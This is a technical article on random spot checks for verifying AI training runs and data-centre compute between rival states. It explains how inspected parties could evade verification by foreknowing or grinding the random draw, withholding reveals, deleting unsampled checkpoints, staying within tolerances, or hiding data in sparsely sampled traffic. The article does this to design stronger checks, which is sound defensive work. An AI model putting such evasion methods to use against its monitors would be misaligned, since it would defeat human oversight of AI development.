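# Random spot checks in verification: commitment timing, the source of the draw, and advance knowledge of inspections

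## How a spot check works and why the draw must follow the commitment

A random spot check verifies a large body of claims by examining a small random part of it. Election officials recount the paper ballots from a few precincts, and arms inspectors visit a few of the declared sites. Researchers have proposed the same method for governments that want to check whether a company or another state trained an AI model as declared. Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the run itself, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the inspector repeat only the stretches between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In all these settings, the check deters cheating only if the inspected party commits to its record before learning which parts the inspector will examine.

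In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to monitor the chips that train large models. In the proposal, the prover is the party under inspection and the verifier is the party that inspects it. The prover is assumed to be a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Spot checks depend heavily on this assumption, because they cannot make cheating impossible and would not deter a prover that does not mind getting caught.

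### Fixing the record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string. A prover that hands over the hash of its record has therefore made a commitment. It keeps the record private, but if it later produces a different record, the hash will not match. (If the record is easy to guess, the verifier could hash its guesses and compare, so a careful prover adds a random string before hashing.)

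If the prover committed to the record with a single hash, proving any one entry would require revealing the whole record. A Merkle tree avoids this. The prover hashes each entry separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left, the Merkle root. To open entry 417 in a list of 1,000 without revealing the other 999, the prover supplies that entry and about ten other hashes, one for each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root.

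The path also fixes the entry's position in the list, which prevents disputes over which entry was drawn. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008), a paper on election audits, calls for officials to number the precincts, machines or ballots before sampling starts and never change the numbers afterwards. Otherwise people can disagree about which precinct is number 417, and whoever wins that dispute decides which precinct is audited.

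A spot check then runs in this order:

1. The prover records its work in pieces that the verifier could examine one at a time.
2. The prover commits to the full list, by sending the Merkle root to the verifier or publishing it.
3. A random draw selects some of the pieces.
4. The prover opens those pieces.
5. The verifier compares each piece with the root, and then tests whether the piece is true.

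*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep learning runs, follows these steps closely. The scientist under inspection cuts the run into segments, saves a checkpoint at the start of each, and records a Merkle root on a ledger at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). The draw comes from a random value that did not exist when the scientist recorded the root, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. In *OVIG* (2026), another protocol for checking training, the company that trains the model commits once, after the whole run. This also prevents the company from swapping in better-looking checkpoints after it sees which intervals the auditors want.

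A prover can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one, and it can also leave entries out. A random draw can catch false entries but not missing ones, because the verifier can only draw from what is listed. To address omissions, Shavit's proposal includes a directory of who owns every AI chip, so that the verifier samples from a list the prover did not write.

### The odds of escape

Suppose that a share *f* of the entries is false and that the verifier makes *k* random draws, putting each entry back before the next draw. One draw misses the false entries with probability 1 − *f*. The draws are independent, so the chance that all of them miss is

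(1 − *f*)^*k*

The escape probability, ε, is the chance that a spot check misses every falsified segment. Suppose a prover has falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments in a training log, and the verifier draws 60 at random. The falsified fraction *f* is 0.05, so ε is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This calculation allows the same segment to be drawn twice, which a sensible verifier would avoid. Without replacement, the first draw misses with probability 950/1,000, and if it does, the second misses with probability 949/999. Multiplying all 60 such factors gives an ε of about 4.2%.

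Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, derives the same product from a game between an attacker and an auditor. He adds that with a truly random draw, the attacker's method of choosing targets doesn't matter. For example, fifty consecutive falsified segments are as likely to go undetected as fifty scattered ones.

The number of random checks needed depends on the share of the record that is falsified and hardly at all on the record's length. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, considers a file of 10,000 blocks on a server that the file's owner does not trust. If the server has corrupted 1% of the blocks, a check of 460 random ones will expose it with probability above 99%, and about 460 would also do for a file a thousand times longer. The method is weak when the falsified share is small.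 Ateniese and colleagues concede that spot checking cannot detect the corruption of a single byte, and in the 1,000-segment log, a prover that falsifies one segment escapes 94% of the time.

Spot checks suit rules that can only be broken on a large scale, because smaller violations take many more inspections to catch. By Shavit's figures for chip inspections, a verifier watching 100,000 chips would need about 60 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that needed about 1/400 as much computing, would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

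The formula also assumes that opening a false segment exposes it. If the verifier's test catches only half of the false segments opened, the escape probability in the 1,000-segment log rises from 4.6% to about 22%. This is a concern for AI logs because hardware noise makes two honest repetitions of the same training steps diverge, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch.

### When the prover knows the draw, or can pick it

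None of these odds hold if the prover learns the draw before it commits. It can then falsify only segments that the verifier won't open. There are 940 of those and it needs 50, so it escapes every time. Even if the verifier opened 900 segments, the 100 left unopened would be enough. The verifier finds no false segments and still reports the usual 95% confidence.

If the prover learns the draw in advance with probability *q*, for example through an informant, and otherwise knows nothing about it, detection falls to (1 − *q*) times its normal value. With *q* at 0.2, detection in the example drops from 95.4% to 76.3%. Opening more segments cannot raise detection above 1 − *q* unless the sample covers nearly the whole log. The 76.3% figure holds only if the prover cheats whether or not it knows the draw. A covert adversary would wait until it knew the draw before cheating, and would never be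 caught.

Rescorla measured a milder leak, from printed tables of random numbers. Election auditors can save effort by starting at a random place in such a table and reading on. An attacker with the same table doesn't know where they will start, but can count which precinct numbers appear least often and tamper there. Rescorla simulated this with a table of 200,000 entries and 1,000 precincts, 10 of them under attack. Auditors who expected 99% detection from checking 368 precincts needed to check 540. Rescorla judges the attacker's advantage modest and probably too small to decide whether an attack succeeds. That seems fair, but the auditors still have to check 47% more precincts.

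A prover can also gain without any foreknowledge, if it can reject a draw that it dislikes and get another. Each draw lets it escape with probability ε. The chance that at least one of *G* independent draws does so is

1 − (1 − ε)^*G*

For the log with 50 false segments in 1,000, and with replacement, this gives:

| Draws the prover can choose from (*G*) | Escape probability with 60 segments opened | Segments to open to bring escape back to 4.6% |
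|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 60 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 74 |
| 10 | 38% | 105 |
| 100 | 99% | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 329 |

The last column is more favorable to the verifier than the middle one, because the extra work grows only with the logarithm of *G*. If the verifier knows the maximum number of redraws, it can plan enough extra work in advance to offset them, but it often cannot know that maximum. Extra work of this kind cannot offset foreknowledge.

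### What a draw needs

Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2019), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, distinguish predicting a random choice, controlling it (setting it outright) and influencing it (making preferred values more likely). In their view, an attacker in an election audit mainly wants influence, to change the sample if it is about to include a compromised site. That is right for an attacker who has already tampered. But an attacker who has not yet tampered, and can still change the results, gains at least as much from prediction, because they can tamper only with sites outside the sample.

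The prover must have no way to learn the draw before the commitment, and the safest arrangement is to make the draw only afterward. Once committed, the prover has to know the draw in order to open the right segments. Calandrino and colleagues apply this rule to elections, where they say officials should wait until the results are "irrevocably committed" before generating the seed, the short random value from which a computer derives the whole sample. They add that officials can then publish the seed at once, so the audit does not depend on anyone keeping a secret.

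A sound draw therefore has to meet four conditions:

- Nobody on the prover's side can predict it until the commitment is fixed.
- Neither side can influence it. This includes blocking it, which Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, lists next to prediction and manipulation among the things that attackers must not be able to do.
- Others can check afterwards that it was fair.
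- Access follows too quickly for the prover to alter the record or the site.

Holding the draw in public does not by itself satisfy the condition about checking. Calandrino and colleagues describe officials who roll dice in public. The dice may be loaded, or a dishonest official may swap them by sleight of hand, so the public can watch the entire procedure without being able to verify that the draw is fair.

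Speed matters most when the inspected item can't be committed to with a hash. If a prover edits a committed log after the challenge, the log no longer matches its root hash, so the verifier can detect the edit. Missiles can't be committed this way, which is why the notice periods in arms control treaties matter so much. The same problem arises with the contents of a chip's memory. Shavit proposes that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model weights in their memory at random times, because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before a snapshot.

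### Where the draw can come from

The simplest source of the draw is the verifier's private choice. The prover cannot predict it as long as the verifier keeps it secret, and the verifier can follow up a suspicion, which a lottery does not allow. But nobody else can tell whether the choice was random, and a verifier that is free to aim its checks can use them to collect secrets. It could ask for the segments in which a company tried out a new training method, or the buildings where a state keeps its newest weapons, and claim it chose them at random. Rival states will expect this of each other and may refuse inspections altogether as a result.

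If the verifier cannot steer the draw, it cannot target particular items, but an opened item can still reveal sensitive information. One checkpoint holds all the weights of the model at that moment, so opening even one fairly drawn segment could be ruinous for an AI company. Shavit proposes that the prover first report only hashes and later open the record inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The verifier learns whether the checks succeeded without seeing the raw data.

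A hash of the prover's own record can also serve as the draw. The hash function takes the commitment as input and produces a list of segment numbers, which anyone with the commitment can recompute. Calandrino and colleagues briefly mention a similar method, a recount in which a complicated function of the preliminary electronic results determines which ballots are chosen. A hash draw needs no outside party, and the verifier can't steer it. The prover can still do so by grinding, which means making trivial changes to the record until the draw is favorable. Each attempt adds one to *G*.

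A public randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random values at stated times. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed the idea in *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983) to let people who do not trust each other sign contracts, make confidential disclosures and send certified mail over an electronic network. These transactions are provably impossible without a trusted intermediary, but Rabin's protocols can use a beacon that emits random integers instead if participants accept a small probability that one cheats the other. A spot check similarly leaves some chance that cheating goes undetected.

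Mell and colleagues define a beacon by three properties. Each message, or pulse, contains a number that nobody outside the beacon could predict. The beacon never releases a pulse before the time stamped on it, and it releases only one number for each time. To use a beacon for an inspection, the two sides agree beforehand on a pulse later than the commitment deadline and on the rule that turns its number into a list of segments. If they leave either open, the redraw problem returns, because somebody can choose the pulse or rule that gives the list they prefer.

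The weak point is the phrase "outside the beacon". In *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, Bennett and Smolin observe that a dishonest operator could broadcast numbers that it generated much earlier and leaked to accomplices. Even if the operator is honest, a hardware supplier could have hidden a predictable generator in the machine. They doubt that analyzing the numbers later would reveal the sabotage.

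Joint generation needs no outside operator. The prover and the verifier each pick a secret random number and exchange hashes of the two numbers. Then they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, so that the result is random if either number was. They have to exchange the hashes first, because otherwise whoever reveals second could choose the result. Each side needs to trust only itself, which probably suits rival states better than a beacon run by someone else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a design for hashing all the data that enters or leaves an AI data centre, uses coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers, to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust.

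Calandrino and colleagues describe a version for elections that needs little more than dice and envelopes. Officials, candidates and concerned citizens roll dice at home, seal the results in envelopes and put them in a transparent locked box. Officials then open the envelopes in front of observers and feed the numbers into a published algorithm, whose output anyone can recompute. The sample is fair as long as at least one participant is honest.

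Even with joint generation, the side that reveals last can work out the result before it reveals, and may claim a computer failure if it dislikes the result. Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, notes that an honest failure and deliberate withholding look the same from outside. If the two sides then draw again, one such failure raises the prover's chance of escaping detection in the 1,000-segment log from 4.6% to 9.0%.

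## Re-running randomly chosen segments of a training log

To spot-check an AI training run, a verifier needs a log detailed enough to repeat any part of the run. Shavit calls this a training transcript. It contains the run's settings (such as the learning rate and random seed), the training data in the order used, and the checkpoints. A checkpoint usually has to hold more than the model's weights, because many training methods, including the widely used Adam, base each update partly on a running average of earlier ones. A re-run that starts without that average diverges from the original run at the first step.

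To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the next *k* batches of data in the logged order, and updates the weights after each batch. This gives the verifier its own version of the next checkpoint. The segment passes if

‖*W*(logged) − *W*(re-run)‖ < δ

where the double bars mean the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance allows for hardware noise. Chips round the result of every addition, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so their totals differ slightly. The differences build up over the *k* steps, which means that longer segments need a larger δ.

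The saving can be large. In a log of 1,000 equal segments, re-running 60 costs 6% of the original computing.

### Proof-of-Learning and the largest updates

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this check in 2021, under the name Proof-of-Learning, to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner would have the log of the training run, while a thief who had only the finished weights would have to invent one.

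Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that the verifier re-ran the segments with the largest updates, where the weights had moved furthest between two checkpoints. Jia and colleagues expected a forgery to show up there. A prover can predict this choice perfectly, because it has all the checkpoints and can rank the updates by size before it hands anything over. Zhao and colleagues compare the rule to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

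In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that a cheater could get a false log past the largest-update check, and *SciCheck* notes that producing such a log can take less computation than honest training. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version of the scheme without first solving hard open problems in learning theory. Choosing segments at random keeps the prover from knowing which ones the verifier will check, but a false segment that can pass the re-run will pass however the verifier chooses it.

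Governments would also face a stronger opponent than a thief. A prover that did the training has the true log to work from, and Shavit allows for a prover that would pay double the cost of a forbidden run to hide it.

### Snapshots at random moments

A log can pass every re-run and still describe a different run from the one that took place on the prover's chips. Shavit's random snapshots of chip memory connect the log to the hardware. (Taps on the cluster's network cables could do a similar job.)

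A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. In every clock cycle, the chip's firmware has a very small chance of pausing the work to copy those weights to the prover's storage and compute their hash. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash to the server, the chip waits for a receipt before resuming. An inspector who later reads the hash can demand the matching weights, and the prover must then supply a training transcript that produces them.

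Random timing keeps the prover from loading fake weights just before a snapshot. Shavit considers letting a trusted server call for snapshots instead, but the prover might swap the weights before passing the call on to the chip. A prover could also keep old firmware that takes no snapshots and install the new version shortly before an inspection, so the chips may have to prove at an earlier date that they have updated.

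A prover with unlimited access to its own chips can tamper with them, which is why inspectors also examine a random sample in person. Suppose a forbidden run takes *H* operations over *T* days, and each of the prover's *C* chips can do *a* operations a day. The run then occupies at least *H*/*aT* chips. If each chip takes *r* snapshots a day on average, a chip that worked on the run for a monitoring period of *M* days holds at least one with probability 1 − e^(−*rM*). The chance that a randomly chosen chip gives the run away is therefore

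*u* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*rM*))

and to catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier must inspect *s* chips in each period, where

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *u*)] × (*M* / *T*)

This is the ordinary escape formula solved for the number of draws. The last factor accounts for long runs, which the verifier has several periods to find.

Shavit worked out examples for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, with one snapshot per chip every ten days and chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. Training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, would have required at least 988 such chips for 30 days. If the prover owned ten million chips, *u* would be about 0.0094%, and the verifier would need about 24,500 inspections a month.

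| Training run (2023 estimates) | Operations | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |

Faster chips make the verifier's task harder because the same run needs fewer of them. For a world with ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, a little fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from before the limit doesn't show that the prover continued past it.

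The snapshots also make an early commitment useful. Shavit suggests that the prover commit to its settings and ordered data when training begins, and that the chip's firmware log the hash. At that point the prover doesn't know what weights the training will produce or when a chip will record them, so it can't prepare a false transcript that ends at the recorded weights.

### Fixing the seed and the order of the data

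A prover that has declared its data may still be able to choose the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it easier to fit a false history to the final model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes removing that choice. The paper uses the name Proof-of-Training-Data for the prover's task of showing which data produced the model.

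The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its own, and hashes the result to get the random seed for the run. Publicly known generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, and anyone who has the hashes of the items can recompute both. Changing one bit of one item gives a completely different order. The prover can't train on one dataset and later claim another, because the checkpoints wouldn't match the order computed from the claimed dataset.

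The 32-bit number lets a developer repeat an experiment with different seeds. It also gives a cheater about four billion seeds to choose from, but Choi and colleagues argue that finding two seeds with similar starting weights or similar orders would take exponentially many guesses.

The verifier can test the order of the data without retraining because a model temporarily fits data it has just seen better than other data. Checking 1% of the data points in each segment takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, so the verifier can check every segment. It then re-runs the segments that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random. The random ones matter because no segment stands out when a prover adds undeclared data evenly throughout the run. A modest addition to only a few segments can still go undetected.

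Neither Shavit's early commitment nor this seed works for online reinforcement learning, because the model's own actions generate the data for the next updates and so the data don't exist when training starts. Where data arrive in large lots, Choi and colleagues let the prover compute a new seed for each lot, but they leave the general case open. A prover could still commit to each batch as the model produces it, which would stop the prover from rewriting batches later but not from selecting them during training.

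### Private and public draws

Zhao and colleagues replace the largest-update rule with the verifier's private choice. The prover divides the run into stages and posts a hash of the weights at the end of each. The verifier waits until the hashes are posted, then uses its own secret to draw a few stages and asks for the weights before and after each one.

The proposal also tries to avoid needing a tolerance for differences between the logged weights and the re-run weights. A public seed fixes every random choice in the training, so the verifier expects a re-run to give exactly the same weights. Because different machines round differently, the proposal includes a fallback in which the verifier would allow a tolerance too small to help a cheater. Such a small tolerance may be optimistic, given how much rounding noise later tests found.

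Nobody else can tell whether the verifier did the work. If no prover cheats, a verifier that wants to save money does best by reporting success without re-running anything, and once all verifiers do that, provers can cheat without being caught. Zhao and colleagues address this by placing harmless deviations in the log as "flags" and paying the verifier for each one it finds.

*SciCheck* (2026) selects segments using the hash of a block produced after each epoch's commitment, so anyone can recompute the selection, though the block's producer may have some influence over the hash. The verifier re-runs each selected segment and divides the distance between its result and the logged weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. It sets the tolerance for this ratio at ten times the largest error it finds when it repeats parts of its own honest run.

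The experiments covered 2,700 training runs of three kinds of small neural network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In one group of runs, the cheater skipped the last part of training and made up the record. The verifier re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each.

| Share of the run made up | Predicted escape, (1 − *f*)^10 | Measured escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
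| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 false runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a made-up segment, which looks like bad luck in a small sample. In the remaining run, the verifier opened the segment in which training had stopped. The prover had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, within that model's tolerance of 0.65. Across the image classifiers, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, where an error of 1 means that the weights in the log never moved. *SciCheck* calculates that the verifier should open 29 segments to catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the record is made up.

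Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains its own reference model. That would defeat the purpose of sampling for a frontier model.

In *SciCheck*, the prover can also tell when no more checks are coming. The number of segments to be opened is fixed at ten, and the ledger reveals them epoch by epoch, so once all ten have appeared, the prover can fabricate the rest of the log without risk. If the draws are spread uniformly at random over 25 epochs, the prover can fabricate about the last two epochs on average. The experiments did not test this, because all the draws were made when each run started and the ledger was not implemented.

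The proposed repair is to decide separately for each segment whether to open it, always with the same probability, so that earlier draws give no information about later ones. This makes the verifier only slightly more likely to miss every false segment. If nine of 83 segments are false, opening exactly ten at random misses all nine 30% of the time, while independent decisions that open ten on average miss them 31% of the time.

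*OVIG*, also from 2026, avoids the leak by making the whole draw after training. The provider posts one root for the final model and one for the list of checkpoints. The audit seed is then

seed = hash("audit", root of final model, root of checkpoints, later randomness)

where the last part is a block hash or beacon value that becomes available only after the provider has posted the roots. A seed made from the roots alone would allow grinding. Including them along with the later value ties the sample to one particular record, so two providers who commit before the same beacon pulse get different samples. The order still has to hold, since a provider that could post its roots after seeing the random value could grind as before.

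The verifiers in *OVIG* compare gradients, the changes to the weights implied by the training data at a given point, because differences between weights can hide a deviation. They compute the gradient at the logged end of the interval and at the end of their own re-run. The difference must stay within three times the largest differences found in honest training on different processors. They can compare 200,000 randomly chosen entries of the gradient instead of all 24.9 million, which makes the comparison 207 times faster. The seed for this second draw also depends on the posted commitments, so the provider can't predict which entries will be compared.

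In each test of a common shortcut, such as leaving out a tenth of every batch, 200 of 1,000 intervals were false. The check caught all 200 and rejected no honest ones. Because it opened all 1,000 intervals, the tests measured how well the gradient comparison works but not the chance that a random sample would include a false interval.

False alarms become more likely with every interval checked. When *OVIG* applied a tolerance calibrated on one dataset to another, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would reject an honest provider about 24% of the time, if the failures are independent. Most of the other changes of setting gave failure rates of 0.1% or less. At 0.1%, the same audit would reject an honest provider about 2.5% of the time, which is still uncomfortably high if a rejection leads to a public accusation against another state.

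Zhao and colleagues and *OVIG* both accept small samples because they only need to make cheating unprofitable. In one *OVIG* example, the provider must deposit $2,436 if the verifiers open 1% of the intervals, and $493 if they open 5%. A deposit is unlikely to deter a government that wants a forbidden model for military reasons, so an agreement between states would need samples large enough to deter cheating without one.

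### How often to commit

The prover can rewrite any part of the training record until it commits to it. If it commits only once, after the run, it may have had weeks to revise the record, and it already knows the final weights that a false history would have to reach. If the prover instead commits every epoch, as in *SciCheck*, it has to fix each part of the history before it knows how the run will end.

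Frequent commitments require more storage and processing, although the Merkle root itself takes up only a few bytes. Each commitment needs at least one new checkpoint, which the prover has to hash and store, and Shavit notes that a single checkpoint can require terabytes. Even for a run that trained only 24.9 million parameters, *OVIG* puts the storage at 90.6 TiB with a checkpoint after each of a million steps, and at 46.5 GiB with one every 2,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, verification adds 14.3% to the cost of the run if the verifiers open 5% of the intervals. With one after every step, the total cost is more than 16 times that of unverified training, largely because the provider and the verifiers have so many checkpoints to process.

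Wide spacing also makes cheating easier to miss, which these overhead figures do not show. A million steps make 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, so opening 5% of them means only 25 draws. If 5% of the intervals are false, there is about a 27% chance that all 25 draws miss them. With intervals of 500 steps, opening 5% means 100 draws, and that chance falls to about 0.5%. By OVIG's figures, the shorter intervals raise the overhead only from 14.3% to 16.7%, though the provider needs about four times the storage. For an agreement that has to catch cheating the first time, the shorter intervals look much better.

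Longer intervals also give a cheater more room within the tolerance. *OVIG* tested a cheater who knew the tolerance and stayed just within it. When the verifier checked the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, this cheater never succeeded on a language model if the verifier repeated one step at a time, but always succeeded with intervals of 2,000 steps. The cheater failed against OVIG's own check at every interval length. Nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the comparison, so it is weaker evidence for OVIG's check than against the distance check.

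### Deleting the segments that were not drawn

The prover must keep every checkpoint until the draw, because it doesn't know beforehand which ones the verifier will request. It can then delete the others to save storage. The verifier has to count any missing segment as a failure. If it accepted a disk fault as an excuse and drew again, the prover could delete its false segments and claim an accident whenever the draw selected one.

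In *SciCheck*, the prover keeps the drawn segments and deletes the others after each epoch's draw, so it never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus those already drawn. This cut storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB for one test network, and by a factor of 5 to 17 across all of them. Shavit's scheme requires the prover to keep the full transcript until the inspection is over, because an inspector may find a snapshot from any point in the run.

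Once the prover deletes the log, a verifier can't sample any more segments from it. The ledger still holds the roots, but an auditor can use a root only to verify a checkpoint that somebody produces. If an informant later points to a particular week of training, or researchers discover that the draw was biased, an auditor can re-examine only the segments that the first verifier opened. Suppose a tenth of a log is false. A first sample of ten segments has about a 35% chance of missing it. If the prover has kept the log, a second sample of ten lowers that chance to about 12%.

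Later auditors also can't apply better tests to parts of the log that have been deleted. Shavit expects verifiers to accumulate secret methods for spotting false transcripts, and a prover that must commit without knowing those methods has reason to be cautious. If the prover can delete most of the log within hours, it only has to worry about the methods that exist on the day of the draw.

The prover can't recreate a deleted checkpoint by training again from an earlier one, because hardware noise would change the weights slightly and the hash would no longer match. Exactly repeatable training would solve this, but it has a high overhead. *OVIG* reports that one way of achieving it, which records how the chips round their results, needs over 1,100 times as much storage as *OVIG*'s own method.

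## Random audits of AI computing between rival states

Re-running segments checks a log that the prover wrote. Rival states would also want evidence not written by the prover, about both training and the everyday use of finished models. Cankaya describes a design for collecting this evidence in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its AI companies and has the most advanced hacking abilities in the world. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks readers to point out its mistakes.

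### Hashing all the traffic first

The design treats a group of AI servers as a closed unit. For running a finished model, the unit can be as small as a few hundred chips. Network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable, sit on every link between the unit and the outside world. When a user sends a request, the following happens:

1. The request enters the unit and the answer leaves it over a tapped link, mixed in with file transfers and other users' traffic.
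2. The verifier's tap hashes the contents of the traffic in small groups of packets. Its circuits are fixed and run no software, and it can't tell a prompt from a file.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, gives both sides the same signal, and both store the hashes.
4. Each side records when the hashes arrive. The tap itself sends no timestamps, because the prover could not be sure that their last digits carried no hidden information.
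5. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results, to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
6. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what it claims each stretch of hashes contains.

Later, the verifier chooses some of the stored hashes and sends the list over a one-way link to a secure evaluation environment inside the prover's data center. Other tightly controlled links bring in the prover's data and send out the verdict, and the environment is otherwise isolated. It contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The prover supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes, the matching manifest entries, and the settings needed to repeat the computation exactly.

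Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation, and tests whether the work followed the agreement, for example whether the prover used an approved model. The computers can pass the heavy computation to fast, untrusted chips. Those chips receive the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so they can't copy the answer. If the three computers agree, the environment releases a verdict to both sides. The verdict may be only a list of the hashes that passed.

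A prover that can't produce data matching a chosen hash fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output or the three computers disagree, an investigation follows. Cankaya leaves the form of the investigation open because it is partly a political question.

### What the later draw depends on

Cankaya sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The verifier chooses the samples after the traffic has passed and both sides hold its hashes, so the two states could publish the audit schedule a year ahead without helping the prover. Only the list of chosen hashes has to be unpredictable while the traffic is passing. If the verifier makes that list on the day of the audit, nobody can leak it earlier.

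The manifest is less secure than the traffic because, in the steps above, the prover writes it but does not commit to it. If the prover could wait for the challenge before explaining its traffic, it would only need an explanation that fits the sampled pieces. It would be safer for the prover to hash each manifest entry soon after the traffic passes and send that hash to the verifier too.

The design also depends on the taps covering everything that goes in or out. Guards, cameras and sensors would monitor the building for other connections, and Cankaya aims to hold any hidden channel below about a kilobit per second, because eliminating such channels entirely is unrealistic. Cankaya and colleagues, whose fingerprinting design uses similar taps, note that taps at the edge of a data center do not directly prevent secret work inside it, though they make it hard to get the results out. Neither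 design covers data centers that the verifier doesn't know about.

The prover must also keep the traffic, or be able to reproduce it bit for bit, for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Once the prover can do neither, the hashes are useless for a new audit, as with a deleted training log.

The challenge must arrive unaltered, because anyone who could change it would control the sample. Cankaya leaves open how to secure this link and where to put the verifier's end. One suggestion is to station a representative of the verifier in or near the building. If the verdict lists the hashes that the environment checked, and the verifier's own computer signs it, the verifier can at least tell whether the environment answered the right challenge. When a fault interrupts an audit, the verifier should repeat the same challenge, because a new draw would give the prover another chance to escape detection.

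### How much a sampling rate lets through

Cankaya expects audits to become useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false.

The checks could eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation produced a given result without revealing its private inputs. They would make the evaluation environment unnecessary. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. A hundred more chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on a published measurement of 803 seconds per proof. If no check failed in a day, there would be 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be almost 5 million requests.

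In a 2026 online discussion of such proposals, participants disagreed about how much hidden communication sparse sampling would allow. One had found, using very small models, that proving a token (a word or part of a word) took more than a million times as long as generating it. If a data center used 0.1% of its computing for proofs, the verifier could check one token in a billion, so the prover could send about a billion false tokens on average before being caught. This participant estimated the hidden communication at a few gigabytes over a whole workload and was not worried by it.

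Another participant, who had consulted specialists, replied that a proof has to cover every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens, each proof would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The first participant answered that the prover could publish hashes of the intermediate values the model stores for each token, so that the verifier could demand a proof of a single step.

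This answer also changed the first estimate. Each step now produces intermediate values as well as a token, and a false step could carry hidden data in all of them. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, these come to about 30 kilobytes per step, according to an estimate the participant got from ChatGPT. A billion false steps could then carry about 30 terabytes, which the participant still thought tolerable.

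"Expect to be caught" is also a loose standard. If the verifier checks one token in a billion, a prover that sends a billion false tokens still has a 37% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 5% only when it sends three billion.

The same audit can look strict or lax depending on the unit used to describe it. In a worst-case estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, 200,000 chips generate 400 million tokens a second, or a billion tokens every 2.5 seconds. Checking one token in a billion would therefore mean about 35,000 checks a day. If they all passed, they would rule out a false share above 0.009%. But if each proof must also cover the earlier tokens, as the specialists argue, the same budget would allow only three or four checks a day, and a day of passed checks would rule out only a false share above 58%. The dispute over what each proof must cover therefore matters much more than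 the exact sampling rate.

Re-running a computation takes far less computing power than proving it. The first participant assumed that the verifier had 1% of the data center's computing power and that a re-run took ten times as much computing power as the original work. The verifier could then check one computation in a thousand.

More frequent checks don't catch differences that each check tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if re-runs have to allow for rounding noise, about 0.1 bits per token remain unverified. For the same 200,000 chips, that comes to 40 megabits a second in the worst case, though exact re-runs could bring it close to zero. How much an agreement could accept depends on how much cheating would matter, which Cankaya and colleagues list as an open question.

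### Sampling while the data pass

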